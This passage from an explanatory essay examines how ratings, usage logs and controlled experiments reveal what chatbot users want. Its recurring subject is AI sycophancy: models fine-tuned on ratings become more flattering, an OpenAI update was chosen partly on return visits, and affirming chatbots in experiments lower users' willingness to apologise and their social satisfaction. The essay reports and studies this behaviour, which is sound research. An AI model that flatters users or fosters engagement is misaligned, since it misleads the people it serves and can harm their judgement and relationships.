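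This result is better than the thumbs data would suggest, but it isn't reassuring, because a preference model meant to protect users should have reduced the problem. The conversations were artificial, and the AI that graded the replies was inconsistent. It sometimes failed one reply and passed another that gave the same advice, only because the second added something like "but you know best".

### Training on ratings and testing the result

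Neither the thumbs data nor OpenAI's account can separate the effect of ratings from everything else that differed. To isolate that effect, researchers can train a model on ratings and compare it with the original. *PRISM-X* did this with 530 people who had rated models for PRISM two years earlier.

They used four versions of Llama, Meta's openly available model. The first was the original. They fine-tuned the second on the pooled ratings from PRISM, and the third on the same ratings together with a learned profile of each person. They gave the fourth, which was not fine-tuned, a written description of the person, based either on demographics or on a summary of what that person had said and preferred in PRISM.

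The participants did not know which version was which. Each wrote an opening message, saw all four replies side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100 and saying what they would pay for each. They did this four times, once each on a subject of their choice, something that mattered to them, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing. This produced 8,473 conversations.

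| Version | Picked after the first reply | Rating compared with the original | Weekly bid compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0% | – | – |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Fine-tuned with individual profiles | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

People preferred the results of training on ratings. The preference was about as strong for emotional wellbeing, a topic PRISM had not covered, as for the other topics. Most of the gain came from the pooled ratings, and the individual profiles added about 1.5 points out of 100.

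Another AI model then scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. The middle column of the next table shows the difference in trait scores between the fine-tuned versions and the other two. The last column shows how many extra rating points went with each additional point of a trait, holding the other traits and reply length constant.

| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Extra rating points for each point of the trait |
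|---|---|---|
| Specificity (concrete, tailored content) | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No detectable effect |

People rewarded specificity most, and fine-tuning increased it. Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking, which people rewarded too. Multiplying the two columns suggests that specificity contributed roughly 2.2 points to the higher ratings, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. If these associations are causal, the fine-tuned models were more popular mainly because they said more concrete things, and partly because they were more ingratiating.

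A point of sycophancy counted slightly less than half as much as a point of specificity. The closeness to the weight in the pottery teacher's example is a coincidence. Specificity is not the same as helpfulness, since a reply can be specific and wrong, and a point on one of the grader's scales may not be equivalent to a point on another.

The result seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that stock phrases of praise barely affected ratings in the original PRISM. The findings may differ because the grader in the later study judged whole conversations and looked for excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement as well as praise.

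Approval may also have caused some of the sycophancy. When a user became more ingratiating, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, and the user then tended to become more ingratiating in return. People who liked a model for some other reason may have been friendlier to it and so brought out more agreement. This makes the link between sycophancy and ratings harder to interpret, but it is less of a problem for the effect of fine-tuning, because the researchers decided which models to fine-tune.

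### Longer replies

Fine-tuning also made the replies longer. Opening replies averaged about 355 characters from the fine-tuned models, 306 from the original and 262 from the version with a written description. Length strongly predicted which opening reply people chose. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds by 1.57, so people would choose a reply over an otherwise similar one 100 characters shorter about 61% of the time.

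When the researchers adjusted for length, the version with individual profiles kept an advantage over the original on every main measure, and that advantage shrank less than the one held by the version trained on pooled ratings. Much of the penalty for the version with a written description disappeared, so its short responses may have put people off more than its attempts at personalisation did.

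Researchers often call this pattern length bias, but it is only a bias if the extra words don't help. The fine-tuned models were trained on PRISM's short, sometimes unfinished replies, which a few more words could improve. In a product whose replies already run to several paragraphs, the same preference for length could produce padding. A developer can't use a preference model that has learned "longer is better" to find the point at which extra length stops helping.

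### Payment and behaviour

Rating a model costs participants nothing, so the researchers also asked how much they would pay, up to $10, for a week's access to each one. They told participants that one model would be chosen at random, and that anyone whose bid for it was at least its cost price would get access at that price. People do best by bidding what access is worth to them, because a lower bid could lose them a good deal and a higher one could make them pay more than the model is worth to them.

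The median bid was $2.50, and 18% of bids were zero. The bids ranked the four versions in the same order as the ratings did. But the sale was hypothetical, as participants learned at the end, and some did not fully understand the rules. Those who correctly answered a test question about the price made lower bids on average, but their bids put the versions in the same order. The extra 43 cents bid for the most popular version is better evidence that people preferred it than of what anyone would pay.

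People bid the most for the model they rated highest 72% of the time. They gave their ratings and bids within minutes of each other, so the bids may largely have repeated the ratings in dollars. People ranked their highest-rated model first in 69% of cases, so even two measures of simple liking did not always match.

The researchers recorded which model people wrote to first after seeing the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each. These behavioural measures agreed with people's explicit judgements only 30–39% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among four models.

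People's behaviour did not necessarily reveal their preferences better than their ratings did. Someone may write more to a model because they enjoy talking to it or because it keeps misunderstanding them. Users sent nearly two more messages in conversations with a technical error after the first reply than in other conversations. They may have been trying again, or longer conversations may have had more chances to go wrong. The study also required people to talk to all four models, which they would not have to do in ordinary use.

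### Simulated raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers sometimes ask an AI to simulate the user. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with GPT-4o, giving it each participant's demographics and their written description of how a model should behave.

When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four versions in the same order as the real users did. They swapped the top two when they read the real users' conversations instead. On average, they were a fair guide to which version was more popular, although ranking only four models is an easy test.

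They were much worse at predicting individuals. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite 40% of the time after reading that person's actual conversations, and 32% of the time after holding its own. Its rankings were also strongly biased towards whichever model came first. In its own conversations, it ranked the first model best in 45% of trials and the last model best in 7%, whereas real people slightly favoured the last.

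A bigger problem for studying character is that GPT-4o was an unusually polite user. On the same 10-point scale, its messages scored 3.4 for sycophancy, while real people's scored 1.2. The models in turn were more sycophantic with simulated users than with real ones. They also reacted differently to changes in a simulated user's behavior, becoming slightly less ingratiating when the user became more so. A developer who tested for sycophancy with simulated users could misjudge both how much there was and how it grew during a conversation.

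### Other sources of sycophancy

Two recent papers argue that researchers have blamed human ratings too readily. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined tens of thousands of comparisons from three collections of human feedback to see whether people preferred the more agreeable reply or the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
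|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers playing users) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Most of the differences are small, and often the agreement was deserved. When a user made a valid factual claim, people in the first two collections favoured the more agreeable reply by about 14 percentage points. The cases where the user was wrong are more worrying. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena users favoured agreement by 23 points, whereas Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement depends on whom developers ask and what they ask them to judge.

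The researchers are right that this weakens the simple story that people just like flattery, but it doesn't make the ratings safe to train on. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in the first two collections, close to the 62% in the pottery teacher's example. If a model is optimized strongly enough for these ratings, even a slight preference for agreement can become a strong habit. As the researchers point out, a model that earns approval by agreeing with users who are right may also learn to agree with users who are wrong.

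Sycophancy can also increase without further training. In a test of 14 models, putting a user's profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

The other paper, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), examines when sycophancy appears during training. It ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, testing the copy of each model that its developers had released from each stage of training. After learning from examples of good replies, but before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

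Results like this depend partly on how the test defines sycophancy. Many tests count how often a model abandons its answer when a user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count mixes up how far the user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a user's objection always lowers a model's confidence in the right answer by two units. A model that starts one unit in favour of the right answer will change its mind, and one that starts three units in favour will not. If training mainly makes models surer of their answers, they can look less sycophantic even though objections still move them just as far.

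There is another reason not to rule out human ratings as a cause of the sycophancy. Yang and colleagues note that many of the example replies came from larger AI models that had also been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy in the examples may therefore have started with human ratings of those models. Studying the open models can't settle this, because the developers of the larger ones haven't released their training data.

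These findings are compatible with *PRISM-X*, which started with a model that had already been through Meta's preference training and found that further training on people's ratings made it more sycophantic. A developer who stopped using ratings would probably remove one source of sycophancy and leave several others.

### Why developers still need ratings

Ratings are very good at detecting failure. In *PRISM-X*, technical errors spoiled the opening reply in about 3% of conversations, and those conversations scored about 56 points lower out of 100. An extra point of sycophancy went with a gain of just over two points. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI often can't predict these failures, so its own tests could miss them.

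A developer who ignored ratings because people reward flattery would lose evidence that people also want concrete answers suited to their situation. People seem to like being asked for their judgements, too. On average, participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of personalisation methods that relied on their explicit judgements at 74 out of 100, and methods that inferred their tastes from such things as chat history or psychological traits at 52.

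Participants' stated preferences were also fairly stable. When the researchers showed them the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although daily use of AI in the group had risen from 5% to 32%. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that it is easy to agree with one's own words, but fewer than half of the participants edited their descriptions, and most edits were small.

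Ratings can teach a model to disagree with users, because in Shapira and colleagues' analysis a few strong objections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of replies, each with one reply that agrees with a user's mistake and one that corrects it. In nine pairs, 55% of raters prefer the agreeing reply, which gives it a lead of log(55/45), or 0.2, in each pair. In the tenth, the mistake is dangerous and 95% prefer the correction, which gives the correction a lead of 2.9. The agreeing replies' leads add up to only 1.8, so gentle training on these ratings would make the model agree less. This works only if raters recognise the dangerous mistake.

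## Usage data

Most people never rate a reply, but everyone who uses a chatbot produces usage data. The developer's logs record when a person came back, how many messages they sent and whether they asked for another version of a reply. Some apps also record when people copy text. This data costs very little to collect, and because it comes from ordinary use, people have no question to misread or interviewer to please.

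Logs also cover far more people than any survey. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, by mid-2025 more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, and users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day. Many of them would never fill in a questionnaire about a model's character. OpenAI found that about 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work, and 11% was mostly personal reflection, exploration or play. A developer who interviewed only business customers would have missed most of this use.

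It is harder to infer what the same people think of a model's character, because each kind of behaviour has several plausible causes.

| What the logs record | Favourable explanation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Return visits | The model was useful last time | Habit, an employer's subscription, or dependence |
| A long conversation | A large task is going well | The user is confused, or can't stop |
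| Switching to another model | The user wants a second opinion, or gives each model part of the job | The user dislikes the reply, or the other model is cheaper |
| A regenerated reply | The user wants more ideas to choose from | The reply missed the point |
| A follow-up correction | The draft is nearly right and the user is refining it | The model made a mistake, or the user is rejecting an accurate reply |
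| Copied text | The user is about to use it | The user doubts it and is checking it elsewhere |

A small diary study shows that people do several of these things for different reasons. *One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had ten people in their twenties record each use of an AI model for four days, 129 entries in all, and then interviewed them. One woman brainstormed an essay with ChatGPT and liked its suggestions, then took the text to Claude for polishing. In ChatGPT's logs, she would look much like someone leaving for a better model. Another woman copied Claude's replies into ChatGPT to test them, asking what it thought in the hope of starting a debate between the two models.

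### Learning from follow-up messages

Follow-up messages seem more informative than other behaviour because users can put their reactions into words. A developer could have an AI search conversations for remarks such as "that isn't what I asked" and train the model to avoid the replies that came before them.

The signal is likely to be noisy even if the AI never misreads a message. Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies and 100 of them fail. After the failures, 60 users write a correction and 40 give up or fix the problem themselves. After the 900 good replies, 90 users write something that looks like a correction, such as "actually, make it shorter", because they have changed their minds. The developer counts 150 apparent corrections, but only 60 followed a failure.

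Three of the ten people in the diary study sometimes blamed a poor reply on their own instructions. One compared complaining after a lazy prompt to a bad driver complaining about the car. A user who thinks this way sends a clearer request and perhaps thanks the model for the next answer, so the logs contain a longer conversation with a pleasant ending despite the poor reply. In *PRISM-X*, too, people's behaviour poorly predicted which model they said they preferred.

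For character, the bigger danger is that users also try to correct replies that are right. If the pottery teacher answers "no, the letter is fine" when a model points out the missing budget, her message looks like a correction. A model trained to avoid such messages would learn not to point out missing budgets.

### When people use a model more and gain less

Long conversations are hard to interpret because users may continue on impulse, even when they don't think it's worthwhile. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away. In the paper's mathematical model, one part of a person decides impulsively whether to eat another crisp, and a second part judges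 whether it is worth eating. The paper treats the second part's judgement as what the person really wants.

Suppose each message to a chatbot takes the pottery teacher 1 unit of time. With the current version, she finishes her letter in five messages, each worth 2 to her, for a net gain of 10 − 5 = 5. With a new version, she sends twelve messages worth 1.2 each on average, and her net gain is 14.4 − 12 = 2.4. Her use rises by 140%, so a developer who counted messages would keep the new version, even though her net gain falls by about half.

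The new version may spread its advice thinly, so that every message is worth 1.2. She is then right to continue each time, since the next message is worth more than the time it takes, but she would have been better off with the old version. Alternatively, the first five messages may still be worth 2 each, and she continues on impulse for seven more that are worth only about 0.6 each, when she would have gained more by stopping. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the version people use most is not the one that serves them best, it appeals more to impulse, holds their interest for longer while giving them less per message, or both.

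The general version needs four quantities. Let v be the average worth of a message while the teacher still has a use for the conversation, and W the worth of whatever else she could do with the time. After each message there is a probability q that she still has a use for more. There is also a probability p that impulse carries her on to the next message whether she has a use for it or not. Then, on average:

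messages sent = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − (p × W) / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the conversation she wanted, and the second covers the rest, where she loses W on each message and gains nothing. If the net value would be negative, she foresees this and doesn't open the chatbot. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, she wants five messages, and the result depends on p.

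| Strength of impulse (p) | Messages wanted | Extra messages | Total | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

A developer who made the chatbot steadily harder to stop using would see conversations grow from five messages to nearly ten, and then the teacher stop using it without warning. This may be why some people who announce they are deleting a social media account were among the platform's heaviest users.

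Mathematically, use can still be a good measure for some products. If nothing a product offers appeals much to impulse, and everything it offers is about equally valuable, the version people use most is close to the best one for them. A chatbot that answers questions about spreadsheets may nearly meet these conditions, but one that people talk to late at night about an argument with a sister probably doesn't.

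Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about feeds of posts and videos, where one item hardly depends on the last. In a conversation, each reply depends on the one before, and the user may have a task that ends. Their model also leaves out habits that build up over months. Still, a reply that ends by offering to do one more thing is rather like autoplay on a video site, since the user only has to type "yes".

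### What would tell the cases apart

Conversation length alone can't show whether users value a conversation or continue it on impulse. Satisfaction surveys give far less data than logs, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out where the logs are reliable. If changes that lengthen conversations also raise satisfaction, the developer can keep using length as a guide. If satisfaction rises with length up to a point and then falls, the product is probably valuable but hard to stop using.

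A developer could also ask people how long they had meant to spend. If the teacher wanted to send five messages and sent eight, the three extra ones imply that p is 0.75. Eliminating this regretted use would be a poor goal, because people who never open the chatbot have none, and a model that is a little harder to leave may also be more worthwhile. If conversations get longer while the number of users falls, that suggests some people have decided the product isn't worth the time.

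Another test is to suggest a break. This makes little difference to someone who still has a use for the conversation, but gives someone who is continuing on impulse a chance to leave. If many people stop, impulse was probably keeping them there. OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025. The example it published asks whether this is a good time for a break and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither button lets users report that they regret the time they spent, so a developer who wanted to measure regret would need different wording.

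### Return visits at OpenAI

In that model, the judging part of the person decides whether to open the chatbot, so return visits should be a better guide to value than conversation length. Similarly, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, and points out that less time in the product often means it worked. The company does look at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful enough to come back to.

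*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the rate at which users returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure by April 2025. OpenAI was then choosing the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew for sycophancy. Engineers had made many candidates and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. According to four employees, A/B tests showed that users preferred the replies of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

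OpenAI chose HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it too eager to keep conversations going. Approval and return visits had both favored it, which must have looked like independent confirmation, but flattery can raise both. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people can accurately estimate how much they get from a visit, and a flattering model distorts that estimate. If the pottery teacher believes that her letter is nearly perfect, she has a considered reason to return tomorrow, so her return wouldn't reflect a lack of self-control.

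Return visits still mattered to OpenAI after the withdrawal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. A company can reach such a target by making its model more useful or more ingratiating, and the number of daily users would look the same either way.

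Heavy use isn't a reliable sign of benefit either. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined platform data with surveys and a controlled study in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for about a month. Extended daily use was correlated with worse outcomes, though people who were already lonely or distressed may have turned to the chatbot more. Whatever the cause, a developer who assumed the heaviest users were the most satisfied would be learning what people value from the group that was faring worst.

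### Early habits

People also return to a chatbot because they have learned how to talk to it. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied how such habits form, using logs of 139,535 conversations by 7,955 users of a website between April 2023 and May 2024. The website offered free access to GPT-3.5, and later GPT-4, to people who agreed to share their conversations. For each opening message, the researchers separated what the person wanted (a story, a piece of code) from the wording around it ("please", "can you help me"), and measured how much each changed from one conversation to the next.

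Regular users brought new kinds of task at a steady rate of about two for every three conversations. But within about five conversations, the average user had settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request, and rarely added another. Users didn't converge on a common style, so there is no sign that they were all discovering the best way to ask.

People tended to keep using the phrases they used early on. Those who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across the 13 words and phrases the researchers tracked, early users later used them 5.7 to 49.4 times as often as everyone else. For comparison, the ratio for the letter "b" was only 2.2.

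Zhu and colleagues call this priming, meaning that early attempts shape later ones. But polite people write "please" from the start and keep doing so. The researchers tried to account for this by giving each person their own baseline in the statistics, which doesn't fully solve the problem because early use of "please" is itself a sign of a high baseline. They acknowledge that logs can't show what caused what. The same doubt applies to their finding that people whose early wording varied more used the site for longer. Someone with many uses for a chatbot would probably phrase requests in more ways and also have more reasons to stay.

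People's wording became less consistent again when they changed model. For 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the first few messages to the new model differed more from the last few to the old one than those last few differed from each other. Some of this may be due to the longer time between the conversations, or to people choosing GPT-4 for different tasks. If changing model does make people relearn how to word their messages, usage in the first weeks partly reflects that relearning, so a dip or a burst of activity would be weak evidence of whether they like the new model's character.

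People's wording differed most from their usual style when they sought emotional support, and less when they asked for code or edits. People seeking support may therefore have more to relearn when a model changes, though the study didn't test this.

The logs contain no ratings, so they don't show whether the settled habits served people well. Zhu and colleagues point out that a chatbot gives some plausible answer to almost any request. A user who gets a mediocre summary may assume it is the best the model can do and never learn that a different request would have produced a better one. If that user keeps coming back, the logs look the same as they would for a satisfied user.

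### Who stays, and who is left to count

If early habits tie people to a model, those who started with it should like it more than those who started with another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports such a difference in a survey of chatbot users with 388 responses. Of the 139 people who rated ChatGPT, the 100 who had used it before any other AI tool gave it an average of 4.16 out of 5, while the 39 who had started with another tool gave it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that the first tool sets people's expectations, and that some stay with it out of status quo bias, the tendency to keep what they have even when alternatives are available.

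A gap of 1.34 points is large for a five-point scale, but habit may not explain all of it. People who started with another chat tool may have done so because ChatGPT's manner didn't appeal to them. The sample is also unusual, because the researchers recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and about 80% of respondents used AI chat tools daily.

Awan and colleagues describe the effort of switching models as negligible, since a user only has to open another browser tab, and 82.4% of their respondents used at least two models. The diary study suggests that switching can also mean explaining one's background again, which makes staying with a model weaker evidence of liking it. Four of its ten participants sometimes stayed with a model because it already had that background. One, a wildlife photographer, said that Gemini knew he was crazy about birds and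 that teaching Claude the same would take too much effort.

Character can also matter from the first day. A woman in the same study found ChatGPT's writing showy and Claude's calm and clear. She said the impression had "solidified" and she still trusted Claude more for writing. Her loyalty began with a preference for Claude's manner, but it may now be so settled that it would stay the same even if either model changed.

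Average ratings from current users are subject to survivorship bias, because the people who disliked a model most have already left. Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot, of whom 600 would rate it 4.5 and 400 would rate it 2. The average is 3.5. If half of the dissatisfied group leaves within a year, the average among the remaining users is almost 3.9, even though neither the model nor anyone's opinion of it has improved.

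New products can have the opposite problem, since people may be enjoying the novelty. In the survey, ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek both averaged 3.78, but more than half of ChatGPT's raters had used it for over 18 months and more than half of DeepSeek's for less than six. Awan and colleagues warn that unhappy users leaving may have raised ChatGPT's average and excitement may have raised DeepSeek's, so the equal scores may not mean people would like the two equally in the long run. Daily users of ChatGPT were happier with it than less frequent users (3.89 compared with 3.28), but this doesn't show that frequent use makes people happier, because people who are unhappy with a tool tend to use it less.

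A developer can avoid part of the problem by counting everyone who started using the model, including those who stopped. Suppose it gives two versions of a model to 1,000 new users each. Three months later, 400 people still use version X and send ten messages a day each, while 700 still use version Y and send seven. X has the higher average among current users, but Y has more messages in total, 4,900 a day to 4,000, and more people chose to keep using it. This test works best with new users because they have no habits formed around either version, though most will have some from other chatbots.

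## Experiments that vary flattery

An experiment can separate the effect of a model's praise from the effect of its advice. Ratings and usage logs can't, because in ordinary use people get both in the same reply. Researchers write two sets of instructions for one model, keeping the tone and format the same and changing only whether the model affirms the user. They randomly assign participants to one version, then ask them separately whether they liked it, whether it was useful, and what happened afterwards.

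If the pottery teacher took part, she might get a friendly reply that called her plans for the class sound, or an equally friendly one that discussed the plans without judging them. The researchers would ask how much she enjoyed the conversation and whether she learned anything useful for her letter. A few weeks later, they would ask whether she had won the grant. If people enjoyed the affirming reply more but learned no more from it, its advice couldn't explain why they enjoyed it more.

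The result also depends on the model used for comparison. People may rate a model that agrees with them higher when the alternative scolds them than when the alternative is impartial.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on quarrels, with 1,604 people in total. The 2026 journal version added a third experiment, which brought the total to 2,405.

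In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read either a reply that sided with them or one that agreed with the forum. In another experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and unacceptable.

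| Effect of the affirming version, compared with the disapproving one | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one had behaved rightly | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

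The model also made the people who rated it more highly less willing to repair the relationship. For real conflicts, willingness fell by 10%, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. People who imagined a dispute also wrote to the other person in it. Of those who had read a disapproving reply from the model, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

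Friendliness doesn't explain these effects on judgement. The researchers wrote each reply to the imagined disputes in both a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no detectable difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends.

But the comparison makes it hard to say how much people like flattery. A 9% gap in quality ratings could mean that people enjoy support, or that they dislike a machine telling them they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, but they had found that people often read "neutral" replies as quiet agreement.

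It's also unclear how much harm the affirming model did in the real conflicts, since nobody knew who had been right, and someone who did nothing wrong has less reason to apologise. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because the forum had judged them, though its judgments may have been wrong.

### Support and information

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes five experiments that address the missing comparison, with 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations in total. The researchers registered their plans in advance. All versions of the AI ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone, format and style. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, and the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side.

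GPT-4o tends to affirm people even without being told to, so to make a neutral version, the researchers had it write a reply and then used a second pass to remove any validating language. This edit may also have made some replies less warm, since a phrase such as "that makes sense" expresses both agreement and warmth.

The researchers first asked 228 people to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some rated how important various kinds of support would be from someone close to them, and others rated how important the same kinds would be from an AI. In a second experiment, 391 people discussed such a situation with the sycophantic or neutral version and rated the support they got.

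| Kind of support | Wanted more from someone close than from an AI | Rated higher from the sycophantic version than from the neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information (practical advice and new perspectives) | −0.04 | 0.07 |

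These figures are values of d, the difference between group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.73 means that a random user of the sycophantic version would give a higher rating than a random user of the neutral one about 70% of the time. With a d of 0.07, this would happen 52% of the time, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

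The sycophantic version therefore did better at the kinds of support people said they wanted more from friends and family than from AI. It was no better at providing information, which they wanted about equally from both.

A general question about helpfulness can hide this distinction. Suppose people's "helpful" rating is the average of how informed and how supported they feel. The neutral version scores 5 for information and 4 for support, so its rating is 4.5. The sycophantic version scores 5 and 5.2, so its rating is 5.1. A developer who asked only about helpfulness would see a 0.6-point improvement and might conclude that the advice had got better, even though people felt no better informed.

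Something like this seems to have happened in the same project's three-week trial, where people rated conversations with the sycophantic version as more helpful. The information scores come from a different group of people, so the two results don't prove that flattery alone raised the helpfulness ratings. But they are good evidence that the word "helpful" is too broad to rule out that possibility.

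Answers to a narrower question can also be misleading. The information question covered new perspectives, which the neutral version was supposed to provide, so that version might have been expected to score higher. Feeling supported may have led people to rate the sycophantic version's information more generously.

Asking whether a model is objective works even less well. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. A developer would do better to ask about something users can check. For example, the pottery teacher can say whether a reply named anything missing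 from her letter, even if she doesn't know whether the reply was fair.

### Choosing between three models

In the fifth experiment, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% chose to keep talking to the sycophantic one. About a third would have picked it by chance.

People who chose the flattering version were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to mention objective advice.

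The reasons people gave for their choice agree with the support ratings from the second experiment. Such reasons can be guesses, as Nisbett and Wilson showed, but the ratings came from people who had used only one version and so had no choice to justify. Both results suggest that the sycophantic version appealed to people mainly because of how it made them feel.

Still, 45.4% preferred another version, so a developer who made every model affirming would disappoint many users. Each conversation also lasted only three turns, so users could probably tell whether a model seemed understanding but not whether its advice worked.

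### Three weeks of affirmation

In the third experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic or neutral version, then thought about discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). The researchers didn't observe the later conversations, so these results only show what people expected.

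The fourth experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants had up to 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version, or were in a comparison group that used none of them. The researchers chose topics on which agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who talked to the sycophantic version consistently felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who talked to the neutral one. They also reported stronger intentions to follow the advice. Most of these ratings stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks, but the feeling of being understood grew, even though the model had no access to earlier conversations.

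The same people were less satisfied with their social interactions outside the experiment than users of the neutral version were, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20). They didn't spend less time with other people. The difference is between two groups, so it doesn't show that anyone's satisfaction fell by that amount.

The researchers think the model changed what people compared their friends and family with. Users of the neutral version felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, but for users of the sycophantic version the gap was only 0.13. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. But the researchers didn't vary the gap directly, so something else could have affected both the gap and social satisfaction.

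Another possible explanation is that the model turned users against the people they were complaining about. The researchers tested this with 1,099 more people and found that a single sycophantic conversation didn't make them blame the other person more. Repeated conversations might have a different effect.

By the end of the experiment, people who used the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. A developer who looked only at ratings of the conversations would have had good reason to keep this version. Researchers found the possible harm only when they asked about something other than the model.

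### Would people choose even more flattery?

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether people want more sycophancy than an ordinary chatbot already provides. They had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger or estimating someone's tax bill. People first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or neither before deciding. The more sycophantic chatbot had the same instructions as the ordinary one, plus a line telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

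The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised favoured the person's leaning. For the other chatbot, the figure was 77%. To see how this affected decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between people who had leaned towards a higher answer and those who had leaned towards a lower one:

change in the gap = effect on those leaning high − effect on those leaning low

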